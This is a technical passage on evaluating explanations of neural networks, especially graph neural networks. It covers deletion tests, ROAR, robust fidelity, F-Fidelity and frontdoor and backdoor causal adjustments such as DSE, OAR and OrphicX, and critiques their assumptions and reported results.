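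Deletion and insertion tests apply the same idea to a whole ranking of words or pixels. A deletion test removes them step by step, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking restores the prediction early.

The scores can be misleading even if the model handles damaged inputs well. If the diner had complained about the waiter twice in different words, deleting one complaint might barely change the output, although the model used both. A fair comparison also needs explanations of similar size, because an explanation consisting of the whole input gets ideal scores, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*.

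### Lost information or a strange input

Deleting the explanation leaves "The soup was warm but the waiter". The probability may have fallen from 0.90 to 0.30 because the complaint is gone or because the sentence breaks off. Suppose the model would give an average probability of 0.70 to natural reviews that finish this sentence without a complaint. The missing complaint then accounts for 0.20 of the fall and the broken sentence for the other 0.40. If the average were 0.30, the missing complaint would account for the whole fall. The experiment gives the same two probabilities in both cases, so it cannot separate the two causes. Testing more reviews would not help, because deletion breaks those as well.

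Sufficiency scores have the same problem, and it is often worse. In MUTAG, a standard collection of molecules, the accepted explanation for why a molecule causes mutations is a nitro group, NO₂. This group has only two bonds, and Zheng and colleagues note that it looks little like the whole molecules in the training data. A low error rate on ordinary molecules therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions will be accurate on such a fragment. Frontdoor adjustment for graphs addresses this by completing the fragment into a realistic graph, while the fixes below change the model or delete less of the input.

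### ROAR and its retrained models

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a fix called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour and train a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that the altered images are no longer outside the distribution the network was trained on. The more the new network's accuracy falls, the better the explainer scores. Hooker and colleagues deleted between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels, trained five networks for each setting and tested 18 explainers on three collections of photographs. As a control, they also deleted pixels at random.

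The random deletions show that a fall in accuracy can be misleading. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network was 76.68 per cent accurate. When the researchers deleted 90 per cent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels held enough information to classify most images, so lost information cannot explain most of the original network's drop in accuracy.

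Three common explainers (raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) seemed to work in tests without retraining. Under ROAR, they did no better than random deletion, and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine estimates from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random deletion.

The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that a retrained network is a different model. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the original model did not use those pixels. If a wolf classifier relied entirely on snow, a network trained on images without snow could learn to use ears and muzzles instead. Its accuracy might hardly change, and a correct explanation of the original classifier would get a poor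 score. ROAR therefore measures how features relate to labels, based on what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model.

Hooker and colleagues supported retraining with an artificial example that also illustrates the objection. Four of 16 inputs carried information about the label, and all 16 contained some of the same noise. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative inputs at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted those inputs. With retraining, it held until they started deleting the four informative inputs, which correctly showed that the ranking was a bad guide to the label. But a linear model fitted to all 16 inputs generally gives the other 12 some weight, because they help it subtract the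 shared noise. Deleting them harms that model, so the fall without retraining partly reflected the model's actual use of those inputs.

ROAR's deletions can also add information. If an explainer marks the outline of each animal, the blanked-out area has the animal's shape, and the new network can learn to classify the animal by that shape. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rong and others (2022) with identifying this problem. Rong's group proposed a variant called ROAD to avoid it, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry an explainer's output is.

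### Deleting words from text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the usual account of the problem. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of a fall is clear, because the output changed when someone replaced the words. How the model would have responded if it had been trained on damaged texts is a question about a different model.

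Their own objection is that the scores partly reflect the model's random starting weights and other design choices. Imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If an explainer deletes a word by substituting a placeholder that never appeared in training, every score depends on the model's output for that placeholder, which is largely determined by those weights and choices. A reader of the explanation expects to learn how the model came to treat words as evidence.

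To compare ways of deleting words, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks. They then deleted 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the deleted words with a placeholder or blocked the model's attention to them. When they filled the gaps with words from a language model, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method, even though this should produce more natural text. But a natural replacement can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label, so low accuracy does not prove that the text was unlike the model's training data.

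Their fix was to train the model on damaged texts from the start. For every training text, they added a copy that kept only 5 to 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. On one dataset, it raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. It also reduced the necessity scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the score for explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points.

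Hase and colleagues take such differences as evidence that off-distribution inputs can heavily influence the scores. Part of the drop may instead occur because training on fragments also teaches a model to use whatever evidence is left. Either way, the scores apply only to the newly trained model. That is appropriate if developers then use this model for the task, as Hase and colleagues intend, but the scores cannot explain the predictions of a model already in use.

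### Deleting less, or fine-tuning a copy

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed a fix for graphs called robust fidelity, which tests the original model without retraining. To measure necessity, it deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ rather than deleting them all. To measure sufficiency, it keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with probability α₂. Each score is an average over many random draws. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary scores, while α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves the graph intact and makes both scores zero. Zheng and colleagues chose α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, which keep the altered graph close to the original.

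Researchers tested the ordinary and robust necessity scores on four datasets in which a known pattern of edges determines the label. Starting from the correct explanation, they removed some of its edges and added irrelevant ones, then checked whether each score fell as the errors grew. An ideal score would have a rank correlation of −1 with the amount of error. For a GCN, a common type of graph network, the ordinary score had correlations of 0.23, 0.10, −0.92 and −0.19 on the four datasets. The robust score had correlations of −0.99 on one dataset and −1.00 on the other three.

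On a GIN, another type of network, the robust score was perfect on three datasets and exactly backwards on the fourth, with a correlation of +1.00. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalised poorly on the fourth dataset. If so, it may not have relied on the known pattern at all, and the score could have described the network correctly even though it disagreed with the benchmark.

Small deletions may still disrupt a fragile model, and a tenth of a large explanation can be a lot to remove. F-Fidelity, from many of the same researchers, therefore tests explanations on a modified copy of the model. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the copy on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. To test an explanation, they delete random parts of it, never removing a larger share of the input than they did in fine-tuning. They use the same copy for every explainer, and fine-tuning cannot leak information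 from the explanations because the deletions are chosen without using them. The scores apply to the original model only if the copy relies on the same evidence.

To test F-Fidelity, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's output and checked whether each measure ranked the noisier versions lower. The table gives rank correlations for one image explainer, GradCAM, when the measures deleted the parts of the image that GradCAM ranked highest. A correlation of −1 means a perfect ranking, and +1 means a completely reversed one.

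| Measure | CIFAR-100 images | Tiny ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Robust fidelity | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order, with noisier ones higher, and even F-Fidelity ranked some incorrectly. All four measures ranked the explanations correctly when they kept the important pixels and deleted the others.

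On two text tasks, ordinary deletion ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler scores for models that tolerate deletion. This is compatible with the large shifts Hase and colleagues found. If damage adds about the same amount to every explanation's score, the ranking stays correct but each measured effect is the wrong size. Ordinary deletion may then be good enough for choosing an explainer, but not for measuring how much an explanation affects a prediction.

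### Irrelevant edges and the choice of deletion

Scores for the same property can also disagree because they are computed from different changes to the input. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) express the common graph scores as the average difference in a model's output over a chosen set of changes to the input. They prove that, for some models and graphs, choosing a different set can move a score across its entire range.

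They also compared three graph networks that produce their own explanations. When the alterations included replacing the part of the graph outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph, LECI had the best sufficiency, at 81 against 78 for GSAT (higher is better). When the researchers only deleted edges, GSAT led by 84 to 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the experiment is better evidence that rankings change easily than that either network is superior.

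A more serious flaw is that necessity scores can fail to penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges. For example, when a one-layer network predicts something about the node at the end of a chain, only the edge to that node's immediate neighbour can affect the prediction. An explanation containing just that edge gets the same ordinary necessity score as one containing the whole chain, because deleting either cuts off the end node. Robust fidelity has the same flaw, since it deletes the relevant edge with the same probability however many irrelevant edges the explanation also contains.

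Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting the same number of edges from every explanation, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If that number is one, a one-edge explanation always loses its relevant edge, but a ten-edge explanation with one relevant edge loses it only one time in ten. They tested this on GSAT explanations by expanding them from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent. On the original network, the robust score rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new score penalised the padding, falling from 54 to 34.

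Even an explanation with a perfect score may be of little use. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a graph network gives every different graph a different internal representation, the only strictly faithful explanation of its prediction about a whole graph is the whole graph. Any shorter explanation of that prediction is only partly faithful.

### Explanations as training guidance

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge an explanation by whether it helps a new model to learn. They train a graph network with a penalty for sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs unlike its training data, such as heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage change in accuracy compared with a network trained without the penalty:

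EGS = 100% × (guided accuracy − unguided accuracy) / unguided accuracy

An increase in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 gives a score of 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two artificial and two molecular datasets, using explanations from eight explainers and the known correct explanations. In their main comparison, the correct explanations improved accuracy by 0.01 to 10.58 per cent. But each figure is the highest among several test sets. This biases the results upwards, so the small gains are weak evidence.

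On MUTAG, most explainers helped less than the correct explanations did, and one reduced accuracy in two of four settings. On an artificial dataset whose labels depended on triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero, mainly because the procedure reduced their explanations to a three-node path. Such paths occur throughout the graphs, so every node counted as important and the penalty had no effect.

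The Explanation-Generalization Score uses a new model to measure the relation between features and labels. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, an explanation that correctly points to the snow should score badly, because snow is a poor guide to wolves photographed in summer. This behaviour would suit a chemist looking for the active part of a molecule, but it would lead an analyst to reject the correct explanation of why the existing classifier predicted "wolf".

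## Frontdoor adjustment for graph explanations

Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE) is a sufficiency test that completes an explanation before passing it to the model. A generator builds realistic graphs around the explanation, and the score is the model's average output for those graphs. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives this score from the frontdoor formula, with the completed graph as the mediator. Completing the graph is a sensible way to avoid off-distribution inputs. The frontdoor argument is weaker, because for a single trained model the formula reduces to a plain average that researchers had already used for images.

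### The "House" example

The example that motivates DSE comes from TR3, a synthetic dataset of 3,000 graphs. Each graph is a random tree joined to a house, a cycle or a crane, and this pattern determines the label. A trained network correctly classified one graph as "House". When Wu and colleagues gave the network only the house pattern, the probability of "House" was 0.21. Another fragment got 0.70, although it contained less of the information that distinguishes houses from the other patterns. Scoring explanations by simply deleting the rest of the graph would therefore rank the worse explanation higher.

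They attribute this to the shift from whole graphs to fragments, which they call D. Their first causal graph connects D with the full graph G, the explanation S and the model's output Y:

G → S ← D

S → Y ← D

D is an abstract variable that combines the training data, the trained network's weights and the explainer. The training data shape the weights, which influence which edges the explainer selects and determine the output. This creates the backdoor path S ← D → Y. Because nobody can measure D as a whole, Wu and colleagues conclude that backdoor adjustment is impossible.

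Their second causal graph adds a completion C, which they call a surrogate, between the explanation and the output:

S → C → Y

S ← D → Y

The argument depends on two missing arrows. There is no direct arrow from S to Y, because the completion is supposed to preserve everything in the explanation that matters to the prediction. There is also no arrow from D to C, because completions are supposed to follow the distribution of real graphs and so escape the shift. If both claims hold, the frontdoor conditions are met: S is the only direct cause of C, and it blocks the only backdoor path from C to Y, which is C ← S ← D → Y. The frontdoor formula then gives

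P(y | do(s)) = Σ_c P(c | s) Σ_s′ P(y | c, s′) P(s′)

where s is the explanation under test, c runs over its completions, s′ runs over all explanations and y is the class that the model originally predicted. For a necessity test, Wu and colleagues apply the formula to the full graph and to the graph without the explanation, then subtract the second result from the first.

### How the generator works

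The completions come from a conditional variational graph auto-encoder, a network that compresses a graph into random vectors and builds a new graph from them. For each node, the encoder computes one mean and spread from the full graph and another from the explanation, then draws half of the node's random vector from each distribution. The decoder takes the vectors of two nodes and outputs the probability of an edge between them. Sampling whether each pair of nodes is connected gives a completion, which can contain edges that the original graph lacked.

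During training, Wu and colleagues hide a random part of each real graph and have the generator restore it. They combine three losses:

- The auto-encoder loss is low when the generator gives the hidden edges a high probability. It also has a penalty that keeps the random vectors close to a standard normal distribution.
- The contrastive loss is low when graphs of the same class have similar vectors and graphs of different classes do not. Its purpose is to make the generator learn the patterns typical of each class.
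- The adversarial loss involves a second network, which receives a graph and a class label and learns to score real graphs above generated ones. The generator learns to make graphs that this network scores highly.

The masking ratio in training was 0.3 for TR3 and 0.6 for the other two datasets. The explanations that Wu and colleagues later tested kept only 15 or 20 per cent of a graph's edges, so the generator had to fill in far more than it had in training.

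They checked the generator by having it complete the true explanations. Their second dataset, MNIST superpixels, consists of 70,000 graphs made from images of handwritten digits. The true explanation for each graph is the part that forms the digit.

| Input to the model | TR3 | MNIST superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation alone | 0.438 | 0.408 |
| True explanation with randomly generated edges | 0.451 | 0.448 |
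| True explanation completed by the generator | 0.603 | 0.552 |
| Full graph | 0.958 | 0.982 |

The generator closed about a third of the gap between fragments and full graphs on TR3 and a quarter on MNIST, more than random edges or two older generators did. But in TR3 the pattern alone determines the label and the tree is random, so a realistic graph containing a house should score nearly as high as an original "House" graph. The remaining gap suggests that many completions still differed from the graphs the network was trained on.

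One reason Wu and colleagues acknowledge is that the generator had limited training data, so some completed sentences in their text dataset were ungrammatical. Another is that it could add edges only between nodes already in the explanation. If an explanation contains only a house, the generator can't add the tree that every TR3 graph has, and the edges it does add may even alter the house's structure.

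### Rankings of six explainers

For the main test, Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by average score, first with plain deletion and then with DSE, and compared both rankings with a reference. For TR3 and MNIST, the reference was precision, the share of an explanation's edges that belong to the true pattern or digit. The third dataset, Graph-SST2, represents sentences from film reviews as graphs whose nodes are words. It has no true explanations, so the reference came from 70 volunteers, who each answered ten questions about which explanations were best.

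The table gives Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones) with the reference. The last column shows the range of the average DSE scores across the six explainers.

| Dataset | Deletion | DSE | DSE scores (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 | 38.61–43.23 |
| MNIST superpixels | −0.142 | 0.943 | 10.77–12.27 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.657 | 0.714 | 95.20–96.39 |

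Deletion failed on TR3 because the network classified many kinds of fragments as cycles. The explainers scored about 33 per cent, with almost no difference between them to rank them by.

Six explainers can be ordered in 720 ways. Only the reference order and the five orders that swap two neighbours in it reach a correlation of 0.943 or more, so a random order has a 1 in 120 chance of doing so. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for two such results. On Graph-SST2, however, 49 of the 720 orders reach 0.714 and 63 reach 0.657. Either result could easily be luck, and the difference between them is not evidence that DSE improved on deletion.

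The ranks also don't show how small some of the differences are. A network guessing among ten digits would give the right one an average probability of 10 per cent, and all six DSE scores on MNIST are barely above that. In two pairs of explainers with adjacent ranks, the scores differ by only 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points. If the order within both pairs were reversed, the correlation would fall from 0.943 to 0.771.

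Agreement was much weaker when Wu and colleagues correlated the precision of individual explanations with their scores, one explainer at a time. They call the improvement for GNNExplainer on MNIST the most notable, with the correlation rising from −0.11 with deletion to 0.17 with DSE. They say the remaining weak correlations show the limits of the generator. Even on this favourable evidence, DSE can help to choose between explainers but is little help in judging whether a particular explanation is good.

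A single case can still look convincing. In a negative review, an explainer picked out words such as "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". The fragment alone scored 0.385, possibly because it was sparse and disconnected, but its average score over 50 completions was 0.913.

### What the adjustment changes

The inner sum in the frontdoor formula is supposed to remove the confounding by D. But a trained network's output depends only on the graph that someone enters. Once that graph is c, it makes no difference which explanation the generator started from, so P(y | c, s′) equals f_y(c), the model's output for c, whatever s′ is. The inner sum then becomes

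Σ_s′ P(y | c, s′) P(s′) = f_y(c) Σ_s′ P(s′) = f_y(c)

because the probabilities P(s′) add up to 1. What remains is

P(y | do(s)) = Σ_c P(c | s) f_y(c)

This is the model's average output over the completions. An analyst can estimate it without any adjustment by generating some completions, running the model on each and taking the mean.

The same average appears in FIDO, an earlier method for images, from *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). FIDO looks for the region that would change a classifier's output most if it were replaced with plausible content. A generative network fills in the region, and the classifier then runs on the new image. In a photograph of a tench (a fish), FIDO marked part of the surrounding net as well as the fish, so the net apparently mattered to the classifier too.

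In an appendix, Wu and colleagues claim that DSE differs from FIDO. They write FIDO's score as Σ_c P(c | s) P(y | c) and call it biased, because it lacks the adjustment for s′. To show the difference, they expand the two inner terms:

FIDO: Σ_s′ P(y, s′ | c)

DSE: Σ_s′ P(y, s′ | c) × P(s′) / P(s′ | c)

For a fixed model, P(y, s′ | c) = f_y(c) P(s′ | c). Substituting this into either line gives f_y(c), so the extra factor in DSE has no effect. For example, suppose the model outputs 0.9 for a completion that could have come from either of two explanations, which are equally common overall. If 80 per cent of such completions came from the first explanation, FIDO's weights give 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9, and DSE's give 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

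The adjustment could matter if the data came from many trained networks and did not record which network produced each output. The networks' weights might then affect both the fragment an explainer selects and the output, so the explanation would carry information about the weights, and P(y | c, s′) could vary with s′. But Wu and colleagues evaluate one trained network at a time, so the weights are constant and cannot be a confounder.

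The original deletion test also had no confounding to remove, since it set the model's input directly, and 0.21 is the correct output for the bare house. Y is the model's output for a fragment in the first causal graph and for a completed graph in the second. DSE therefore replaces the question with a more useful one about realistic graphs that contain a house, rather than correcting the estimated effect of entering the house alone.

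Overlap would be a problem even if the adjustment had an effect. The formula requires P(y | c, s′) for every pairing of a completion c with an explanation s′, but a completion always contains the explanation it came from. For example, a completion without a cycle never occurs with an explanation that is a cycle. For such pairs, P(s′ | c) is zero, so the factor P(s′) / P(s′ | c) is undefined.

If an analyst left these pairs out, the weights would no longer add up to 1. For example, if the explanations that fit inside a completion made up 5 per cent of all explanations, an output of 0.9 would count as 0.045. Running the model on the completion fills in the missing values, but the output is then the same for every s′, so the adjustment changes nothing.

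### What the generator knows

The assumption that D does not affect C is also doubtful. Wu and colleagues include the training data in D, and their generator learns to imitate graphs of the same kind. By their own definition, D then affects the completions, which violates the frontdoor conditions. This does no harm when the model and generator are fixed, for the same reason that D was not a confounder.

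The encoder's access to the full graph G is more worrying, because G changes from one case to the next. The generator is supposed to provide P(c | s), the distribution of completions given the explanation alone. But Wu and colleagues define the random vectors only through an encoder that also takes G, and they describe no separate version for evaluation. The completions then depend directly on G, which opens the backdoor path S ← G → C.

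Suppose an explainer selects an irrelevant twig from the tree in a "House" graph. If the generator takes the full graph as input, it may restore part of the house, and the house's effect on the prediction would be attributed to the twig. The contrastive loss could make this worse, since it trains the encoder to preserve information about the class. Without that loss, the gain from completing the true explanations on TR3 fell from 0.165 to 0.068. This gain may come partly from better completions and partly from the class information in the full graph.

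It is unclear from the published scores how large the leak is. On Graph-SST2, all six explainers scored above 95 per cent, including the one the volunteers liked least. A leak could produce this result, but plain deletion also gave scores between 89 and 96 per cent on that dataset. A large leak is unlikely on MNIST, where the scores were close to chance.

The generator would score better on one of its tests if information about the full graph leaked to it. Following Frye and colleagues, Wu and colleagues complete random fragments and measure the squared difference between the model's output for the full graph and its average output for the completions. This is a good test when the generator receives only the fragment, because the true conditional average gives the smallest expected error. But a generator that also receives the full graph could get a perfect score by copying it, and every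 fragment would then look like a complete explanation.

### Chloride and the amino group

A perfect generator with no access to the full graph would still have the weakness of conditional averaging, which in the earlier example of two equal inputs gave credit to an input that the model ignored. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu et al., 2023) describes the same problem for molecules. In a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, those with a chloride atom (−Cl) always carry an amino group (−NH₂) too. Of the two, only the amino group causes mutations. A generator that has learned that they occur together adds an amino group whenever it completes a fragment containing a chloride, so the chloride gets a high score.

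Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for molecules with an amino group and 0.1 for the rest, whether or not they have a chloride. All completions of the chloride contain an amino group, so the chloride's score is 0.9. If half of all molecules have an amino group, attaching the chloride to randomly chosen remainders would give 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This equals the average output over all molecules, as it should for a part the model ignores.

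A score of 0.9 fairly describes how much information the chloride gives about the prediction, and Wu and colleagues say that their scores should reflect the discriminative information in a fragment. But they also call the score a causal effect, and the chloride has no effect on this model. Their results on TR3 could not have exposed this problem, because the tree is random and gives no information about the pattern attached to it.

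### Keeping most of the original graph

Fang and colleagues propose a measure called OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness, where OOD stands for "out of distribution"). It keeps the explanation and makes small changes to the rest of the original graph. If the explanation contains everything the model relied on, these changes should hardly affect the output. The procedure is:

1. Train an auto-encoder on the dataset to reconstruct whole graphs.
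2. Keep the explanation and delete a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the rest of the graph. Repeat this many times.
3. Run the model on each altered graph and record its output for the original class.
4. Average the outputs, giving more weight to graphs that the auto-encoder reconstructs well.

The weight of altered graph i is (1/L_i) / Σ_j (1/L_j), where L_i is the auto-encoder's reconstruction loss on that graph. Graphs unlike the training data are hard to reconstruct, so they get less weight. SimOAR, a faster version, drops the auto-encoder and weights all altered graphs equally, but deletes only a small share of the edges.

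OAR avoids the error with the chloride. If an explanation contains only the chloride, some of the random deletions break up the amino group, so the output falls and the explanation gets a low score. But OAR tests the model only on graphs close to the original. If a molecule has two amino groups and the deletions rarely damage both, almost any explanation will score well. Like OAR, the robust sufficiency score of Zheng and colleagues keeps the explanation and deletes a little of the rest.

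Fang and colleagues compared OAR with DSE, using six explainers and four datasets. The reference was recall, the share of the true explanation's edges that an explainer found. The table shows the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that each measure put in the same order as recall. Random scores would match the recall order for about half the pairs.

| Dataset | Deletion | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
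| BA3 (artificial) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 (artificial) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST superpixels | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Some of the printed ranks behind these figures do not match the printed scores. When the ranks are recalculated from the scores, deletion and DSE both order 4 of the 15 pairs correctly on MNIST (0.27), and deletion falls to 0.67 on BA3. With either set of ranks, DSE does about as well as the deletion test it was meant to replace, and OAR does much better than both.

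The results on MNIST contradict the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues had found that GNNExplainer ranked first by DSE, which agreed with its precision. In the new test, GNNExplainer had the highest recall of the six explainers, at 54.63 per cent, but the lowest DSE score. The two tests used partly different explainers, and the earlier one measured precision rather than recall. DSE's rankings are probably unstable, as the tiny differences between its scores on MNIST already suggested. A careless or hostile rerun seems unlikely, because three of the researchers behind OAR had also worked on DSE, and the team used the published code and settings.

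Comparing six explainers again provides little evidence about other kinds of explanations, so Fang and colleagues also scored randomly chosen connected fragments that contained known shares of the true edges (recall). The OAR and SimOAR scores generally rose with recall, but the deletion and DSE scores fell among the fragments with high recall.

OAR did less well on individual explanations. On four node-classification datasets, its agreement with recall was between 0.44 and 0.56, compared with 0.34 to 0.41 for DSE. As Fang and colleagues define it, agreement is again the share of correctly ordered pairs, so random scores would get about 0.5, or less if many explanations have the same recall. Like DSE, OAR seems to rank explainers better than it judges single explanations.

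OAR also relies on a second opaque network to identify which graphs look realistic. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR partly because it doesn't need this network and partly because it is faster.

### Completions in the search for an explanation

Completions can also help choose an explanation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use them in an explainer called ProxyExplainer, which searches for a small fragment that still predicts the model's original output. It judges each candidate by averaging the model's output over generated graphs, called proxies, given the fragment. This formula matches the reduced form of DSE, but Chen and colleagues reach it without a frontdoor argument.

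ProxyExplainer builds a proxy by joining the outputs of two auto-encoders. One reconstructs the candidate explanation, and the other produces a varied version of the rest of the graph. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to make proxies resemble the original graphs, and the explainer, which learns to choose better fragments.

Chen and colleagues used three properties of graph structure to measure how far the true explanations and the proxies were from the original graphs. On MUTAG, the combined distance was 1.032 for the true explanations and 0.317 for the proxies. On Alkane-Carbonyl, another set of molecules, the distances were 1.479 and 0.237. Some of the proxies' similarity to the original graphs comes from using the rest of the original graph as input, so a proxy may contain evidence that the candidate explanation lacks, as with DSE.

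ProxyExplainer's explanations were more accurate than those of five other explainers on all six datasets. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy as how often a randomly chosen edge from the true explanation got a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. On MUTAG, ProxyExplainer scored 0.977, compared with 0.863 for the runner-up. Its lead over the same runner-up on MUTAG was tiny under the robust scores of Zheng and colleagues, at 0.040 to 0.037 for necessity. The experiments did not include DSE, and they tested whether proxies help to find known explanations, not whether the average measures an effect correctly.

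More recent work has tried to avoid generating completions. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) defines an explanation as sufficient if the model's predictions for all graphs containing it are close to its prediction for the original graph. A good completion method would estimate the distribution of those predictions, which the paper calls "generally difficult to evaluate". Its method, STORE, instead retrains a stand-in network on graphs with randomly weighted edges, but the stand-in may not rely on the same evidence as the original.

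*RAW-Explainer* (2025) uses an auxiliary network for knowledge graphs, whose edges record relations between entities. Earlier versions of this approach trained the auxiliary network on graphs with edges dropped uniformly at random. The paper points out that explanations in knowledge graphs usually concentrate around a few entities, so uniform deletion may train the network on the wrong kind of fragment. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), tests of graph explanations still often ignore the shift from whole graphs to fragments.

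## Backdoor adjustment for features and concepts

Overwriting the age field in a loan application leaves out any effect of age on the applicant's savings and credit history. Concepts in a text and features that a network has learned have no field to overwrite. Researchers have used backdoor adjustment for treatments like these.

### Latent factors in OrphicX

OrphicX, an explainer for graph neural networks by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), looks for causes among latent factors, which are numbers that an auto-encoder learns and can use to rebuild a graph's edges. Each node has 16 factors. Training gives the first three a large effect on the target network's prediction, and Lin and colleagues call these causal and the other 13 spurious. A decoder turns the causal factors into a weight for each edge, and the edges with the highest weights form the explanation.

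In their causal graph, the latent factors produce the edges, and the edges and node attributes together determine the prediction. In a molecule, the edges are bonds and the attributes say what kind of atom each node is. Lin and colleagues regard the attributes as a confounder and adjust for them:

P(y | do(z_c)) = Σ_x P(y | z_c, x) P(x)

where z_c stands for the causal factors and x for the attributes of all the nodes in a graph. They estimate this by sampling:

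1. Choose a value for the causal factors.
2. Draw five sets of node attributes from the dataset.
3. For each set, draw 100 values of the spurious factors.
4. For each of these, generate two sets of edges from all the factors.
5. Run the target network on every combination of edges and attributes, and average the 1,000 outputs.

The effect measure is information flow, which compares these averages across 25 values of the causal factors:

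I(Z_c → y) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_y P(y | do(z)) log [P(y | do(z)) / P̄(y)]

z runs over the values of the causal factors, and P̄(y) is the average of P(y | do(z)) over them. The flow is zero if setting the factors makes no difference. With two equally likely settings that give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the flow is 0.03 bits, and with 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.53 bits. The second difference in probability is four times as large as the first, but the flow is about 18 times as large. Information flow also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a factor makes a class more or less likely.

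OrphicX learns by maximising the information flow from the causal factors to the model's prediction. Its training objective also rewards realistic graphs, small explanations, and explanations that produce nearly the same output as the full graph.

In the main test, Lin and colleagues kept only the explanation and checked whether the target network still predicted the same class. On an artificial graph with house-shaped patterns attached, six-edge explanations from OrphicX preserved the prediction in 97.1 per cent of cases, compared with 94.1 per cent for Gem, the runner-up. On the Mutag molecules, with 70 per cent of the edges kept, the figures were 77.2 per cent for OrphicX and 71.4 per cent for Gem. The test measures sufficiency by deleting the rest of the graph, so it has the usual problem of off-distribution inputs.

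They also added noise to the factors. Noise in the causal factors lowered the target network's accuracy from 93.5 to 82.6 per cent, but noise in the spurious ones lowered it only to 92.6 per cent. Training had therefore concentrated the influence in three factors, as intended. Neither experiment tests whether the adjustment was necessary.

### Whether node attributes confound

Node attributes are confounders only if they influence both the causal factors and the prediction. The auto-encoder's encoder takes the attributes as input when it computes the factors of an existing graph, so there they do influence the factors. But the generative half assumes that the factors come from a standard normal distribution regardless of the attributes. If the attributes don't influence the factors, P(x) equals P(x | z_c), and the adjusted average equals the ordinary P(y | z_c).

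If the encoder's version is correct, adjusting for attributes may not be enough. The encoder also reads the original edges, which influence both the causal and the spurious factors. This opens a second backdoor path from the causal factors to the prediction, through the original edges and the spurious factors. The estimate draws the spurious factors from P(z_s | z_c, x), but intervening on z_c would leave their distribution as P(z_s | x). The two distributions are the same only if the causal and spurious factors are independent among graphs with the same attributes.

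An analyst using OrphicX can also set the factors directly, since the decoder generates edges from any values. The adjustment formula then mainly determines which attributes to combine with those edges. This is again a choice between marginal and conditional averaging, and OrphicX uses marginal averaging.

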